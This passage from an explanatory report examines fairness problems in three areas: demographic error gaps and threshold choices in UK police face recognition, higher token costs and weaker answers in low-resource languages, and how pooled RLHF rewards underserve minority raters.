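In 1,000 searches for people from each group who are not in the database, with the same threshold of 0.8 for everyone, about 99 of the searches for Black women would return a wrong person, compared with 4 for Black men and 1 for White women. The average error rate of 2.7% is far below the rate for Black women and far above the rates for the other two groups. The rate was also higher for people aged 21 to 29 (5.2%) than for those over 41 (0.1%).

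The scores are also not calibrated across groups. Suppose half of the people police search for are in the database and the threshold is 0.7. When a search returns somebody, the right person is among the candidates about 87% of the time if the search is for a White woman, but 58% of the time if it is for a Black woman. An officer who gives both results equal weight will be wrong more often about Black women.

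The ratio between groups is less reliable than the existence of a gap. At a threshold of 0.8, the false-match rate for Black women was almost 100 times the rate for White women, but the rate for White women is based on roughly one false match in 800 searches. One more false match would have halved the ratio. As the threshold falls to 0.7, the ratio drops to about 5, while the difference grows from 10 percentage points to 57. The difference is more useful than the ratio for judging how many people a setting might harm.

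Raising the threshold to 0.9 removes the gap in false matches but creates one in correct matches, because the software then misses 17% of Black men but only 1% of Asian men. A missed match usually doesn't harm the person in the photograph, and may benefit them if they are guilty. But it can harm a victim whose attacker the police fail to find, or the family of a missing person.

On these photographs, police could have avoided most of this conflict by using a threshold of 0.85. The hit rate is 97.4%, only 1.6 percentage points lower than at 0.8, while the overall false-match rate falls from 2.7% to 0.2%. Black women still have the highest false-match rate, at 1.2%, but the laboratory considered the differences at this setting too small to test for statistical significance.

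The rates would differ in real searches. The volunteers' photographs were mostly sharp and well framed, whereas police often start with CCTV footage. The real database also holds about 19 million custody photographs, which gives each search many more chances to find a lookalike. If a search of one database has a 1% chance of a false match, a search of a database ten times the size, with the same mix of photographs, has a nearly 10% chance.

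### How far the best systems have closed the gaps

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) tests face matchers that companies submit and publishes their error rates by age, sex and region of birth. The evidence on the best systems seems to conflict. The Security Industry Association's *What NIST Data Shows About Facial Recognition and Demographics* cites six suppliers whose search software had "undetectable" differences in false positives in an earlier NIST report. But CaraComp's *Facial recognition technology* (2026) reports, citing the Federation of American Scientists, that in March 2025 the best system's false-positive rate for West African women over 65 was 358 times its rate for Eastern European men between 35 and 50.

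Both can be true, because the larger figure compares two extreme groups and a high ratio can still mean very few errors. If the software wrongly matches one pair in 10 million for the men, 358 times that rate is about one pair in 28,000 for the women. That might hardly matter for unlocking a phone, where the software compares two faces. In a search of a million photographs, however, it would produce about 36 false matches for a woman and usually none for a man. The association represents the security industry and CaraComp sells face comparison software, so neither is a disinterested source on NIST's results.

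The National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Idemia Facial Recognition Algorithm* (2025) gives more direct evidence of what a newer system can do. It reports a British test of the planned replacement for the police software, using the same volunteers. Idemia's scores are on a different scale from Cognitec's, so their thresholds are not comparable. At any threshold from 3,052 to 3,981, the software found every person who was in the database and returned nobody for those who were not, so there were no errors that could differ between groups.

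Outside that range, some differences reappeared. At a threshold where 2% of all searches gave a false match, the rate was 3.8% for Black women and 1.1% for White women. This gap was not statistically significant, and it was much smaller than Cognitec's gap of 9.9% against 0.1% at a similar overall rate. At a very strict threshold that found 95% of people overall, the hit rate was 90.2% for Black women and 95.3% for Black men, a statistically significant difference. The best systems can therefore avoid measurable gaps on good photographs if the operator chooses a suitable threshold, but the scores still differ somewhat between groups.

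According to Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software*, Cognitec's submissions to NIST also made clear gains after 2018, and its 2025 product used a newer algorithm than the one British police had. Part of the British disparity may therefore have come from continuing to use old software.

### Who ends up on the list of suspects

When a police search produces a false match, someone in the database may become a suspect because they look like the person in the probe image. Most of these lookalikes belong to the same ethnic group and sex as that person, so both the software and whom police search for affect who appears on the list of possible matches.

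The National Physical Laboratory estimated the combined effect for searches that follow the pattern of arrests in England and Wales. At a threshold of 0.7, White men would make up 29% of the top-ranked false candidates, Asian men 27% and Black men 16%. One can calculate from the arrest figures that White men would be the subject of 69% of these searches, Asian men 7% and Black men 9%.

The laboratory emphasises that the mix of people police search for can affect this list more than bias in the algorithm does. That is a fair point about the number of false candidates from each group, but the disparity remains, since Asian men's share of the false candidates is almost four times their share of the searches.

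### The higher threshold and its reversal

The Home Office, the British interior ministry, added face searches to the Police National Database in 2013 and upgraded the software in 2021. Wilding and Boffey report in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* that tests after the upgrade showed a sevenfold increase in correct matches, and more false positives for women than for men.

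According to Wilding and Boffey, who used internal documents, police chiefs learned from the laboratory's work in September 2024 that the software was more likely to suggest wrong matches for women, Black people and people aged 40 and under. The National Police Chiefs' Council ordered a higher match threshold, which significantly reduced the bias. It reversed the decision the following month, after forces complained that they were getting fewer "investigative leads". The share of searches with a possible match had fallen from 56% to 14%.

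The number of leads is a proxy for what police want, which is to identify the right person. The two can move very differently. Suppose police run 1,000 searches and a third of the people they are looking for are in the database. With the laboratory's overall error rates, the results would be:

| Threshold | Searches that find the right person | Searches with only false matches | Total with a lead |
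|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 332 | 217 | 549 |
| 0.8 | 330 | 18 | 348 |
| 0.85 | 324 | 1 | 325 |
| 0.9 | 306 | 0 | 306 |

Raising the match threshold from 0.7 to 0.85 gives police 224 fewer leads, of which 216 are false. A manager who judged the system by the number of leads would see a 41% drop in performance, even though it found only eight fewer of the right people. This metric gives true and false leads equal weight, so a low threshold looks productive partly because of false leads from the groups that the software confuses most often.

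The real fall, from 56% to 14%, was larger than any in the table. One possible reason is that the bigger database had been producing many more false matches. Another is that blurred images lower the scores of true matches too, in which case the higher threshold excluded people police needed to find. To tell which explanation is right, police would have to follow up the leads at each setting and record how many were correct, not just count them.

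The Home Office and the police chiefs refused to tell Wilding and Boffey which threshold police now use. According to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of the laboratory's tests, the software at its operational setting returned the right person in over 99% of searches when that person was in the database. In the laboratory's results, that rate corresponds to a threshold of about 0.8 or lower. This suggests that police use a threshold at which the gaps in false matches are clearly visible.

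### How much human checks can correct

Police defend a low threshold on the grounds that the software only suggests candidates. A trained operator compares the faces, then an investigating officer reviews the match and looks for other evidence. If these checks work, a false candidate takes up a few minutes of an officer's time, while a missed match could leave a violent offender free. It would then make sense to accept many false candidates to find a few more true ones. According to the police chiefs' documents, the higher threshold "had a significant negative impact on operational effectiveness", and forces had reported no wrongful arrests from these searches as of November 2025.

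This argument has merit, particularly for poor images, where a strict threshold might exclude most true matches. The laboratory tested only the software, so its false-match rates do not measure how often people are wrongly suspected. But the checks have to be very good, because the software selects the people an officer is most likely to confuse with the suspect.

Good checks may prevent most of the harm from false matches but leave the ratio between groups unchanged. Suppose police run 10,000 searches for Black women and 10,000 for White women, none of whom are in the database, with a threshold of 0.75. At the laboratory's rates, about 3,850 searches for Black women and 320 for White women would return false matches. If officers catch 99% of the false matches in each group, about 38 remain for Black women and 3 for White women.

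In November 2026, the police inspectorate for England and Wales, HMICFRS, published an inspection of how well the checks work. Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026), a summary of the Guardian's coverage, quotes the inspectors as finding that some investigators "didn't know that RFR results were intelligence rather than evidence". (RFR, or retrospective facial recognition, means searching with images taken earlier rather than scanning a crowd live.) Some investigators did not make enough further enquiries before acting, and in a few cases officers relied so heavily on a match that they took inappropriate action. Inspectors also found that users had uploaded blurred images and images with several faces.

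According to CaraComp, the inspectors also found gaps in the records, so police could not always show why somebody had become a suspect. This weakens the argument based on the absence of reported wrongful arrests. A count of arrests also leaves out people whom police questioned and released. In a case involving a different system, Shaun Thompson says that London police detained him for 30 minutes after live cameras wrongly identified him, but did not arrest him.

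CaraComp also cites inspectorate figures showing that police ran 291,341 searches in the year to March 2026, and that 74% returned at least one possible match. The 74% may not cover exactly the same searches as the earlier figures, but it is much closer to the 56% before the threshold rose than to the 14% afterwards.

### The official response up to November 2026

Home Office ministers learned of the bias in October 2024 and received the laboratory's final report in April 2025, according to a government answer on Parallel Parliament's *Police* page. In December 2025, the Home Office published the findings and opened a consultation on new laws for face recognition. It said that police had reissued their training and guidance, and that it had bought a replacement algorithm and asked HMICFRS to carry out the inspection.

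The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which regulates data protection, learned of the problem only the week before it responded. In the ICO's *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025), deputy commissioner Emily Keaney called it "disappointing that we had not previously been told about this", despite the office's regular contact with the Home Office and police. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK ICO Demands “Urgent Clarity” on Facial Recognition Bias Claims* reports that the ICO asked the Home Office for an explanation before deciding what to do next. The APCC, the association of elected police and crime commissioners, also criticised the software's "concerning in-built bias".

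The ICO later audited police forces' use of face recognition. According to Local Government Lawyer's *Police forces must make sure there is clear senior oversight*, the ICO found that forces met its standards in some areas but that compliance was "inconsistent overall". It called for better training, clearer records and stronger senior oversight.

On 4 November 2026, a week before the inspection report came out, the government announced plans for a new legal framework, which is not yet law. The Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026) promises independent tests for bias by age, sex and race, and a new watchdog that could seek a court injunction to stop a force that breaks the rules from using the technology.

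The Home Office had expected the replacement algorithm to be in operation in 2026 but now says forces can adopt it from 2027. It describes the algorithm as "highly accurate and without bias". A year earlier it said, more precisely, that police could use the algorithm at settings with no significant variation between groups. The laboratory found such settings with good photographs and warns that police may have to adjust the threshold for images of different quality.

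If blurred CCTV images lower the scores of true matches so that they overlap with those of strangers, no threshold will avoid both missed matches and false ones. Police forces would then have the same reason as in 2024 to ask for a lower threshold. The November announcement does not mention match thresholds. An independent test of the software at one threshold would offer limited protection if police could later lower it to get more leads.

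## Language models and languages that take more tokens

Language models such as GPT and Claude read and write text in tokens, chunks that may be a whole word, part of a word or a single byte. The same content takes more tokens in some languages than in others. Companies that sell access to these models usually charge developers by the token, so it costs more to build a service in those languages. The models' answers in those languages are often worse too, for partly different reasons. The higher price comes largely from the method that creates the tokens, whose objective is to represent a collection of training text in as few tokens as possible.

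### How byte-pair encoding chooses tokens

Before developers train a model, they build its vocabulary, a fixed list of tokens. Most use byte-pair encoding (BPE), which starts from single characters or bytes and repeats three steps until the vocabulary is full:

1. Count how often each pair of neighbouring tokens occurs in the training text.
2. Add the most frequent pair to the vocabulary as a new token.
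3. Replace every occurrence of the pair with the new token.

Suppose the training text contains nine copies of the English word "sun" and one copy of "jua", the Swahili word for sun, and the vocabulary has room for two new tokens. The text starts as 30 letters. The pairs s+u and u+n each occur nine times, while j+u occurs only once. The algorithm breaks the tie by taking whichever pair comes first, which is s+u. Merging s+u shortens the text to 21 tokens, and then merging su+n shortens it to 12. "Sun" is now one token, while "jua" is still three.

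Foroutan, Meister and colleagues (2025), in *Parity-Aware Byte-Pair Encoding*, describe BPE as an approximate way to maximise the compression rate of the training text:

Compression rate = amount of text ÷ number of tokens

Each merge saves one token for every occurrence of the pair, so most of the vocabulary goes to the languages with the most text. If there had been room for four new tokens, "jua" would have become a single token too. A larger vocabulary therefore helps the rarer languages, once the more frequent pairs in the common languages have been merged.

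The way computers store text adds to the problem. Most tokenisers, the programs that split text into tokens, start from bytes. In the usual encoding, UTF-8, an unaccented Latin letter takes one byte, a Cyrillic or Arabic letter takes two, and a letter in Devanagari, the script used for Hindi, takes three. The Hindi word "sūraj" (sun) has four Devanagari characters, so it starts as 12 tokens. The algorithm needs several merges to assemble the letters before it can combine them into the word.

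### What researchers measured in 2023

*Language Model Tokenizers Introduce Unfairness Between Languages* (Petrov, La Malfa and colleagues, 2023) compared 17 tokenisers on the same 2,000 sentences in 200 languages. It divided the number of tokens in each language by the number in English and called this ratio the premium. With the tokeniser OpenAI used for GPT-4, the premium was 1.48 for Portuguese, 3.04 for Arabic, 11.70 for Burmese and 15.05 for Shan, a language of Myanmar. One Shan word for "you" took nine tokens, compared with one for the English word.

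Feeding the model raw bytes, without merges, would shrink the largest premiums but not remove them, because Shan needs 3.94 times as many bytes as English for the same content. In *Do All Languages Cost the Same?*, Ahia, Kumar and colleagues (2023) trained tokenisers on text with the same content in every language. Differences remained even with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, so unequal amounts of training text are not the only cause. But large premiums are not inevitable. Petrov and colleagues found that a tokeniser built for Indian languages had premiums of only 1.01 to 1.26 for 14 of the 16 languages it covered.

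More tokens also mean a longer wait and less room in the context window, the maximum amount of text a model can handle at once. ChatGPT's window was 4,096 tokens when Ahia and colleagues tested it on summarising news articles, and they usually could not fit even one worked example alongside an article in Telugu or Amharic. In most languages where examples did fit, adding them improved ChatGPT's results. The researchers also found that the languages with higher costs and worse results tended to be spoken by people less able to afford the service.

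### An example in money

Suppose a health ministry runs an advice service that answers a million questions a year. In English, each question takes 500 tokens and each answer 300. OpenAI currently charges some business customers $2 per million input tokens and $12 per million output tokens for GPT-5.6 Terra. At those rates, the year's questions cost $1,000 and the answers $3,600, for a total of $4,600.

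For other languages, the bill depends on the tokeniser. *The Invisible Language Tax* (Serval, 2026) reports that the GPT-5 family uses a tokeniser that OpenAI introduced in 2024. *Inherited Weights* (Câmara, 2026) measured the premiums for that tokeniser and the 2023 one on translations of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. The table applies both sets of premiums to today's price.

| Language | Premium, 2023 tokeniser | Yearly cost | Premium, 2024 tokeniser | Yearly cost |
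|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 1.00 | $4,600 | 1.00 | $4,600 |
| Swahili | 1.98 | $9,100 | 1.42 | $6,500 |
| Hindi | 5.41 | $24,900 | 1.53 | $7,000 |
| Tamil | 9.55 | $43,900 | 2.31 | $10,600 |
| Yoruba | 4.63 | $21,300 | 3.14 | $14,400 |
| Amharic | 9.99 | $46,000 | 6.76 | $31,100 |

These figures are rough because they leave out any tokens the model uses for reasoning before it answers, and they rely on the assumption that medical questions have the same premium as a legal declaration. The premium can vary a lot with the choice of text. For Yoruba on the same 2024 tokeniser, *The African Language Tax* (2026) reports a premium of 1.85 instead of 3.14. Its figure for Amharic, 7.37, is closer to Câmara's.

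Long documents can widen the gap further, because OpenAI doubles the input rate for requests above 272,000 tokens. A document that takes 50,000 tokens in English costs 10 cents as input. The same document in Amharic takes 338,000 tokens and costs $1.35, or 13.5 times as much, if the higher rate applies to the whole request.

In the earlier cost-per-head example, a programme with a fixed budget left out the expensive group. Here the company will serve anyone, but the customer pays for the extra tokens. An Ethiopian ministry with $4,600 to spend could answer about 148,000 questions in Amharic instead of a million. People who use a free chatbot don't pay for the extra tokens, but a long conversation will still fill the context window sooner.

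### How far newer tokenisers have narrowed the gap

OpenAI's 2024 tokeniser removed 88% of the extra tokens for Hindi but only 36% for Amharic. *Hello GPT-4o*, which announced the change, gives a sample greeting in Gujarati that fell from 145 tokens to 33. Microsoft found that token counts fell by 79% for Malayalam and 38% for Kashmiri, but not at all for Manipuri.

OpenAI had roughly doubled the vocabulary, from 100,000 tokens to 200,000. However, Gubler (2026), in *Tokka-Bench*, compared seven tokenisers and concluded that how developers divide the vocabulary matters more than its size. Serval's measurements of seven tokenisers in current use are consistent with this. The tokeniser from the French company Mistral has the lowest premium for French (1.31), and the one from the Chinese company DeepSeek needs fewer tokens for Chinese than for English (0.95). For Khmer, the main language of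 Cambodia, the premium is 14.32 with Mistral's tokeniser and 2.43 with the one for Google's Gemma 3. *The African Language Tax* gives a premium of only 2.47 for Amharic on Gemma 4, so the much higher figure on OpenAI's tokeniser reflects a choice about which tokens to include.

Serval also tested how such a choice affects English speakers by training tokenisers with 50,000 tokens each on mixtures of English and French. Raising the French share of the training text from zero to 25% cut the French premium from about 1.82 to 1.17. Raising it further to 75% reduced French token counts by only another 2.3%, while English counts rose by 3.8%. As in the one-number example from the training experiments, the smaller group gets most of its improvement early, with little loss to the larger group. The trade-offs would presumably be harder for a vocabulary that has to serve a hundred languages and several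 scripts than for one that serves two related languages.

A low premium can also hide levelling down, because the ratio falls if English needs more tokens. On one set of 1,000 sentences, the tokeniser for Anthropic's current Claude models had a slightly lower French premium than DeepSeek's (1.42 against 1.46). Yet it used 54% more tokens for the French text, because it splits both languages more finely. A customer comparing companies therefore needs the price of processing a whole document, which depends on both the token count and the price per token.

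### Changing the objective to parity

Foroutan and colleagues changed BPE to maximise the compression rate of whichever language is compressed least. Before each merge, their parity-aware version finds the language that currently needs the most tokens for the same content, then merges the most frequent pair in that language's text. This applies the worst-group objective from the training experiments to the vocabulary instead of the model.

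With two merges, the parity-aware version would encode "sun" as su+n and "jua" as ju+a, so both words would take two tokens. The training text would take 20 tokens, compared with 12 under ordinary BPE, because nine of its ten words are English.

The researchers tested the method on 30 languages, using a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens. They measured inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is zero when every language needs the same number of tokens. The coefficient fell by 89%, from 0.064 to 0.007. Overall compression hardly changed, at about 36 tokens per line of text with either method.

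The test behind that result contained the same sentences in every language, so each language had equal weight. Measured this way, parity added almost no tokens overall. It adds none in the two-word example, where the average is two tokens per word under both ordinary BPE (one and three) and the parity-aware version (two and two). A company whose customers mostly write in English would give English more weight, and would probably see its total number of tokens rise under the parity-aware version.

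The team also trained models with 3 billion parameters on a hybrid version, which makes half of its merges in the ordinary way. Average accuracy rose in 14 of 22 languages and fell in six, mostly by less than the margin of error. Fairer token counts thus made little difference to the models' accuracy.

Developers cannot simply swap the tokeniser of a finished model, because the model has learned what each token in its old vocabulary means. *Reducing Tokenization Premiums for Low-Resource Languages* (Churchill and Skiena, 2026) proposes adding tokens to a finished model for characters that its vocabulary splits up. In tests on 12 languages, a small model often represented text encoded in fewer tokens much as it had represented the same text before. The savings may be modest for languages whose letters the vocabulary does not split. When Serval added 24,269 French tokens to the tokeniser of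 Alibaba's Qwen3, the French premium fell only from 1.56 to 1.43.

### How much worse the answers are

Researchers call a language "low-resource" if little digital text exists in it. The leading models now do nearly as well in some of these languages as in English, at least on exam questions. Anthropic's *Multilingual support* gives scores for four current Claude models as a percentage of their English scores. The best reaches 99.2% in Swahili and 98.5% in Yoruba. An earlier version of the page gave 89.8% and 80.3% for Claude Opus 4.1, a 2025 model. The settings differ between the two versions, and the new scores exclude up to 1.7% of questions, which is about as large as the remaining gap for Yoruba. But the 18-point improvement in Yoruba is too large for these differences to explain.

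The gaps are larger in other tests. *DeepSEA* (2026) evaluated models in Southeast Asian languages. Google's Gemini-3.7-Flash scored 99.2 in mathematics in English and 96.4 in the low-resource languages. Its scores for answering questions about a passage were 87.9 in English and 81.7 in the low-resource languages. If the mathematics score is the percentage of correct answers, the model made more than four times as many mistakes in the low-resource languages as in English.

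*Measuring the Cross-Lingual Comprehension Gap* (2026) gave five models the same evidence in English and in 16 other languages. It scored their answers from 0 to 1 by how many words they shared with the correct answer. Claude Sonnet 5 had the highest English score, 0.489, but also the largest average loss in other languages, 0.101, about a fifth of its score. Gemini 3.6 Flash scored lower in English but lost only 0.063. Ranking the models by their English scores would not have identified the one that performs most equally across languages.

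Writing in a low-resource language seems harder for models than understanding it. *African Languages AI Safety Readiness Report* (2026) found that translation into African languages was the hardest of seven tasks, though the models tested were older ones. *Round-Trip Translation Reveals What Frontier Multilingual Benchmarks Miss* (2026) had models translate text through a series of languages and back. Gemini-3-Flash scored 93.0 with high-resource languages and 79.4 with low-resource ones. The next-best model scored 64.4 with low-resource languages.

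Users also need to know when a model is likely to be wrong. Grimbly (2026), in *Equal Difficulty, Unequal Confidence*, tested this with open models of up to 32 billion parameters in 16 African languages. A service could let a model answer only when its confidence is high enough to keep the error rate as low as in English, and pass all other questions to a person. On one exam, the model could then answer only 7.6% of the questions in African languages. This is partly because the questions were harder for these models in African languages, and the comparison cannot separate that effect from unreliable confidence estimates. The leading commercial models may do much better.

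### What causes the gap in quality

The most obvious explanation is a shortage of training text. In the comprehension study, the gap generally widened as a language's digital resources fell. But the study also notes that these resources correlate with a language's family, script and tokenisation, so the pattern does not show which of these factors matters.

*The Token Tax* (2025) links more tokens per word to lower accuracy in 16 African languages, but languages that take many tokens usually also have little training text, which could explain the lower accuracy too. Foroutan and colleagues tested the effect of token counts more cleanly by changing the tokeniser while keeping the source of the training text the same. Accuracy barely changed, which suggests that token counts are not the main cause. However, their ordinary tokeniser already produced fairly similar token counts across the 30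 languages, so the experiment cannot show what removing a tenfold difference would do.

Languages may also compete for a model's limited number of parameters, so training that improves its English might leave less room for Khmer. *DeepSEA* offers some indirect support, since the leading commercial models held up well in low-resource languages while open-weight models, which anyone can download, got much worse. If the commercial models are larger, this competition could explain the difference, but so could better training data. Developers have as little incentive to collect that data as to record unusual speech, because these languages hardly affect the average.

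Anthropic's earlier scores came from an English exam that professional translators had put into 14 other languages. Using the same questions everywhere makes the comparison fair in one respect, but the questions still reflect what English-speaking examiners thought worth asking. A model could do well on them in Yoruba by using information it learned in English, and still answer questions about Nigerian law or local farming poorly. Translation errors, by contrast, would make the gap between languages look larger than it is. Multiple-choice exams also don't require the model to write in the language, which is where the other evidence shows the biggest problems.

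### Whether the problem is temporary

One could argue that speakers of every language will soon have good, cheap systems because prices keep falling and models keep improving. There is considerable evidence for this on quality. *M-GATE* (2026) found that average translation scores for low-resource languages rose from 0.33 to 0.51 over successive models, and that the best recent models reach about 0.74. Scores for high-resource languages rose only from 0.82 to 0.85, partly because they were already near the top of the scale.

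The support is weaker on price. Prices would have to fall by 35% for the advice service to cost as much in Hindi as it now costs in English, by 68% for Yoruba and by 85% for Amharic. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* reports that the model costs 20% less than its predecessor. The price of OpenAI's cheapest line has fallen faster. The English service would cost $460 on GPT-5.6 Luna and $200 on GPT-6 Luna, a drop of 57%, which is enough to offset the premium for Hindi but not for Yoruba or Amharic. OpenAI's most capable model, GPT-6 Astra, costs $10 and $50 per million tokens, more than twice as much as GPT-5.6 Sol at its promotional price.

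Price cuts also apply to English, so they don't change the price ratio between languages. Only a new tokeniser changes that ratio, and companies replace tokenisers much less often than models. OpenAI's tokeniser dates from 2024 and the GPT-5 family still used it in 2026, so newer models in that family gave Amharic speakers better answers without reducing their premium.

The two disadvantages can also reinforce each other. A developer who cannot afford to use a leading model in Amharic may choose a cheaper one or download an open-weight model, but weaker models tend to lose the most performance outside English. Among the four current Claude models, the Yoruba score ranges from 87.0% to 98.5% of the English score.

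## Preference training and raters who are in the minority

Even in English, a language model can serve people badly if their preferences or ways of writing differ from those of the people who helped train it. After a model has learned to predict text, developers tune it to give answers that people like. In the usual method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), raters compare answers and the developers combine their choices into a single score. Because training maximises that score, the finished model may no longer give answers that only a minority of raters want.

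### How comparisons become a reward

RLHF has three steps:

1. Developers train the model on examples of good answers.
2. Raters see a prompt with two answers and choose the better one. Developers fit a reward model, a second model that gives every answer a score, to these choices.
3. The language model practises writing answers that score highly, with a penalty for moving too far from its starting behaviour.

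The second step normally uses the Bradley-Terry formula, where r is the score, or reward:

Probability that a rater prefers A to B = e^r(A) ÷ (e^r(A) + e^r(B))

The formula's prediction depends only on the difference between the two scores. It predicts that raters will choose A half the time if the scores are equal, and 90% of the time if A's score is 2.2 higher.

Suppose 80% of raters prefer answer A nine times in ten, while the other 20% prefer it one time in ten. In the pooled data, A wins 74% of comparisons (0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1). The fitted reward therefore puts A ahead by 1.05, and a model that maximises it gives everyone A. The next table shows how often people in each group would prefer the answer they get to the alternative.

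| What the model does | Majority | Minority | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always gives A | 90% | 10% | 74% |
| Gives A or B at random | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Gives each group its usual favourite | 90% | 90% | 90% |

The penalty in the third step can preserve some variety only if its weight is large. If the starting model gives A and B equally often, the tuned model gives A 74% of the time with a penalty weight of 1, and more than 99.99% of the time with a weight of 0.1.

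### What a pooled reward leaves out

A comparison records which answer a rater prefers but not how much the choice matters to them. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) gives the example of a chatbot that advises students on college admissions. Most of its users come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. RLHF therefore trains the chatbot to mention the grant less.

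Suppose that 80 of 100 students have high incomes and lose 1 point of convenience each when the chatbot mentions the Pell Grant, while the other 20 gain 50 points each. Mentioning the grant produces a net gain of 920 points but loses 80% of the comparisons. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover the average benefit from comparisons alone, however many there are. Pooling the comparisons ranks answers by average benefit if the disagreement between raters follows the same pattern for every answer, but here it does not, because mentioning the grant affects one group far more than the other.

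They also prove that, with unlimited data and randomly chosen pairs, the fitted reward ranks answers by their Borda count. This is a voting rule that scores each option by how often it beats the others on average. With two answers, the more popular one wins. With three or more, the result can be less obvious. Suppose 60% of raters rank three answers X, Y, Z and the other 40% rank them Y, Z, X:

| Answer | Wins against the first rival | Wins against the second rival | Average |
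|---|---|---|---|
| X | 60% (Y) | 60% (Z) | 60% |
| Y | 40% (X) | 100% (Z) | 70% |
| Z | 40% (X) | 0% (Y) | 20% |

Y gets the highest reward although most raters prefer X. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) treats this as a known failure of the Borda count, which can fail to select an option that beats every other one head-to-head. In this example, the minority get their first choice and the majority get their second, so pooling doesn't always favour the majority. The outcome depends partly on which other answers the raters see.

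Raters can also manipulate the result. If the 60% falsely ranked Z above Y, Y's average would fall to 40% and X would win.

### Training for the least satisfied group

*MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) proves that a single reward cannot represent groups with different preferences. The 80/20 example shows why. A reward fitted to the majority alone would put A ahead by 2.2, and one fitted to the minority alone would put B ahead by the same amount. The pooled reward is wrong by 1.15 for the majority and by 3.24 for the minority. The proof gives a minimum for this error, and that minimum is larger for groups that are smaller or have more unusual preferences.

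Their alternative fits a separate reward model for each group, then trains the language model to maximise the reward of whichever group is currently least satisfied. Raters don't have to be labelled by group, because the method assigns each rater to the reward model that best predicts their choices, refits the models, and repeats. In a test with two groups, it had sorted every rater correctly after four rounds, although the researchers had specified the number of groups.

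In a first experiment, 80% of the comparisons favoured film reviews with positive sentiment and 20% favoured short ones. A small language model trained on the pooled reward wrote positive reviews but did not keep them short. A model trained for the least satisfied group wrote reviews that were both short and positive. This was a favourable case for the second approach because the two preferences are easy to satisfy together.

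A second experiment measured how well a single reward model predicted each group's choices as the balance of raters changed:

| Majority raters per minority rater | Accuracy for the majority | Accuracy for the minority |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 66.8% | 70.4% |
| 2 | 72.8% | 48.8% |
| 6 | 72.4% | 45.2% |
| 10 | 71.6% | 42.0% |

When majority raters outnumber minority raters two to one, most of the damage has already occurred, and the reward model predicts the minority's choices no better than chance. A group can therefore lose most of its influence even when it supplies a third of the raters.

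Chakraborty and colleagues then tuned a larger model and counted how often its answers beat the original model's. Averaged over three pairs of groups, the model trained on a reward pooled from majority and minority raters at ten to one won 55.0% of the time by the majority's preferences and 45.4% by the minority's. Training for the least satisfied group gave 56.6% and 57.2%. But that model seems to have learned from equal numbers of raters from each group, so a fairer comparison is with a reward pooled at one to one, which gave 55.2% and 52.9%. By that comparison, the minority group gained about four points, on a test with only 50 prompts. GPT-4 both simulated the raters and judged the results, so the experiment shows that the method can work but not how much real users would gain.

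*Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF* (Ramesh, Hu and colleagues, 2024) applies the worst-group training from the earlier image experiments directly to the language model, without a separate reward model. The method also adds each person's group to the prompt, so the model can learn a different answer for each group.

The researchers tested the method on survey questions about politics, religion and other subjects, with 309 to 712 examples each from Nigeria, Egypt, India, China and Japan. Compared with ordinary training, it improved accuracy for the worst-served country and narrowed the gap between countries. If the researchers numbered the countries in the order they list them, the two worst-served were Egypt and Japan, and Japan had the most data. In that case, having too few examples cannot be the only reason a group is served badly.

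Ramesh and colleagues acknowledge that the method can lower average performance and offers little advantage when groups are similar in size and difficulty. In their survey test, the right answer for each country was the option most of its respondents chose, so a model could score perfectly for all five countries without reflecting the views of the minority within each.

Siththaranjan and colleagues propose a less drastic change: having the reward model estimate a range of scores for each answer. A wide range indicates that raters disagree for some reason not recorded in the model's data. They tested this on data in which some raters had judged how helpful answers were and others how harmless, with no labels showing which was which. One version of their method explained 89% of the variation in scores for the helpfulness data and 77% for the harmlessness data, but only 53% when they combined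 the two.

Developers can use this information by scoring each answer near the bottom of its range, which penalises answers that some raters would strongly dislike. The researchers tried this on prompts designed to trick a model into giving harmful answers. An ordinary reward model scored the harmful answer higher 25.1% of the time, compared with 13.4% for their cautious version. The cautious version was slightly less accurate on helpfulness, at 66.2% against 68.2%. The hidden difference was between two sets of instructions, so the test does not show how well the method would detect a disagreement between social groups.

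### Who the raters are

All these methods can protect only groups represented among the raters. *Decoding Alignment* (Chalkidis, 2025) surveys what developers have published about their raters. For InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, OpenAI hired 40 contractors. About 53% were in Southeast Asia and 17% in the United States, three-quarters were under 35, and 90% had a degree. OpenAI selected them partly for how well their judgements agreed with its researchers', which would tend to exclude people with unusual preferences. For the research behind the first Claude model, Anthropic's raters all lived in the United States, 68% were White, and more than 70% had a degree.

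Chalkidis found hardly any such details for later models. Developers also increasingly use ratings from a model that follows written principles, which gives the people who write the principles much of the influence raters used to have.

Meta has since released a much broader collection of comparisons, which Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) describe in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*. The table compares it with the data Anthropic released and with PRISM, an earlier attempt to recruit more varied raters.

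| Collection | Raters | Comparisons | Not in English |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's data | 115 | 169,352 | 0% |
| PRISM | 1,500 | 27,172 | 1% |
| Meta's Community Alignment | 3,603 | 233,319 | 66% |

Meta's raters came from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. But Zhang and colleagues argue that broader recruitment achieves little if the answers raters choose between are all alike. Someone grieving might want an answer that draws on their faith, but if all the answers are secular, they cannot show this preference by choosing one.

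To find out how common the problem was, they surveyed 15,000 people in the same five countries and gave the same 60 everyday prompts to 21 models. People's preferences varied widely within each country, but almost all the models' English answers reflected secular values and emphasised individual self-expression. These answers matched only 41% of people's preferences. When a model wrote four answers to the same prompt, on average only 15% of the sets included one that reflected traditional values.

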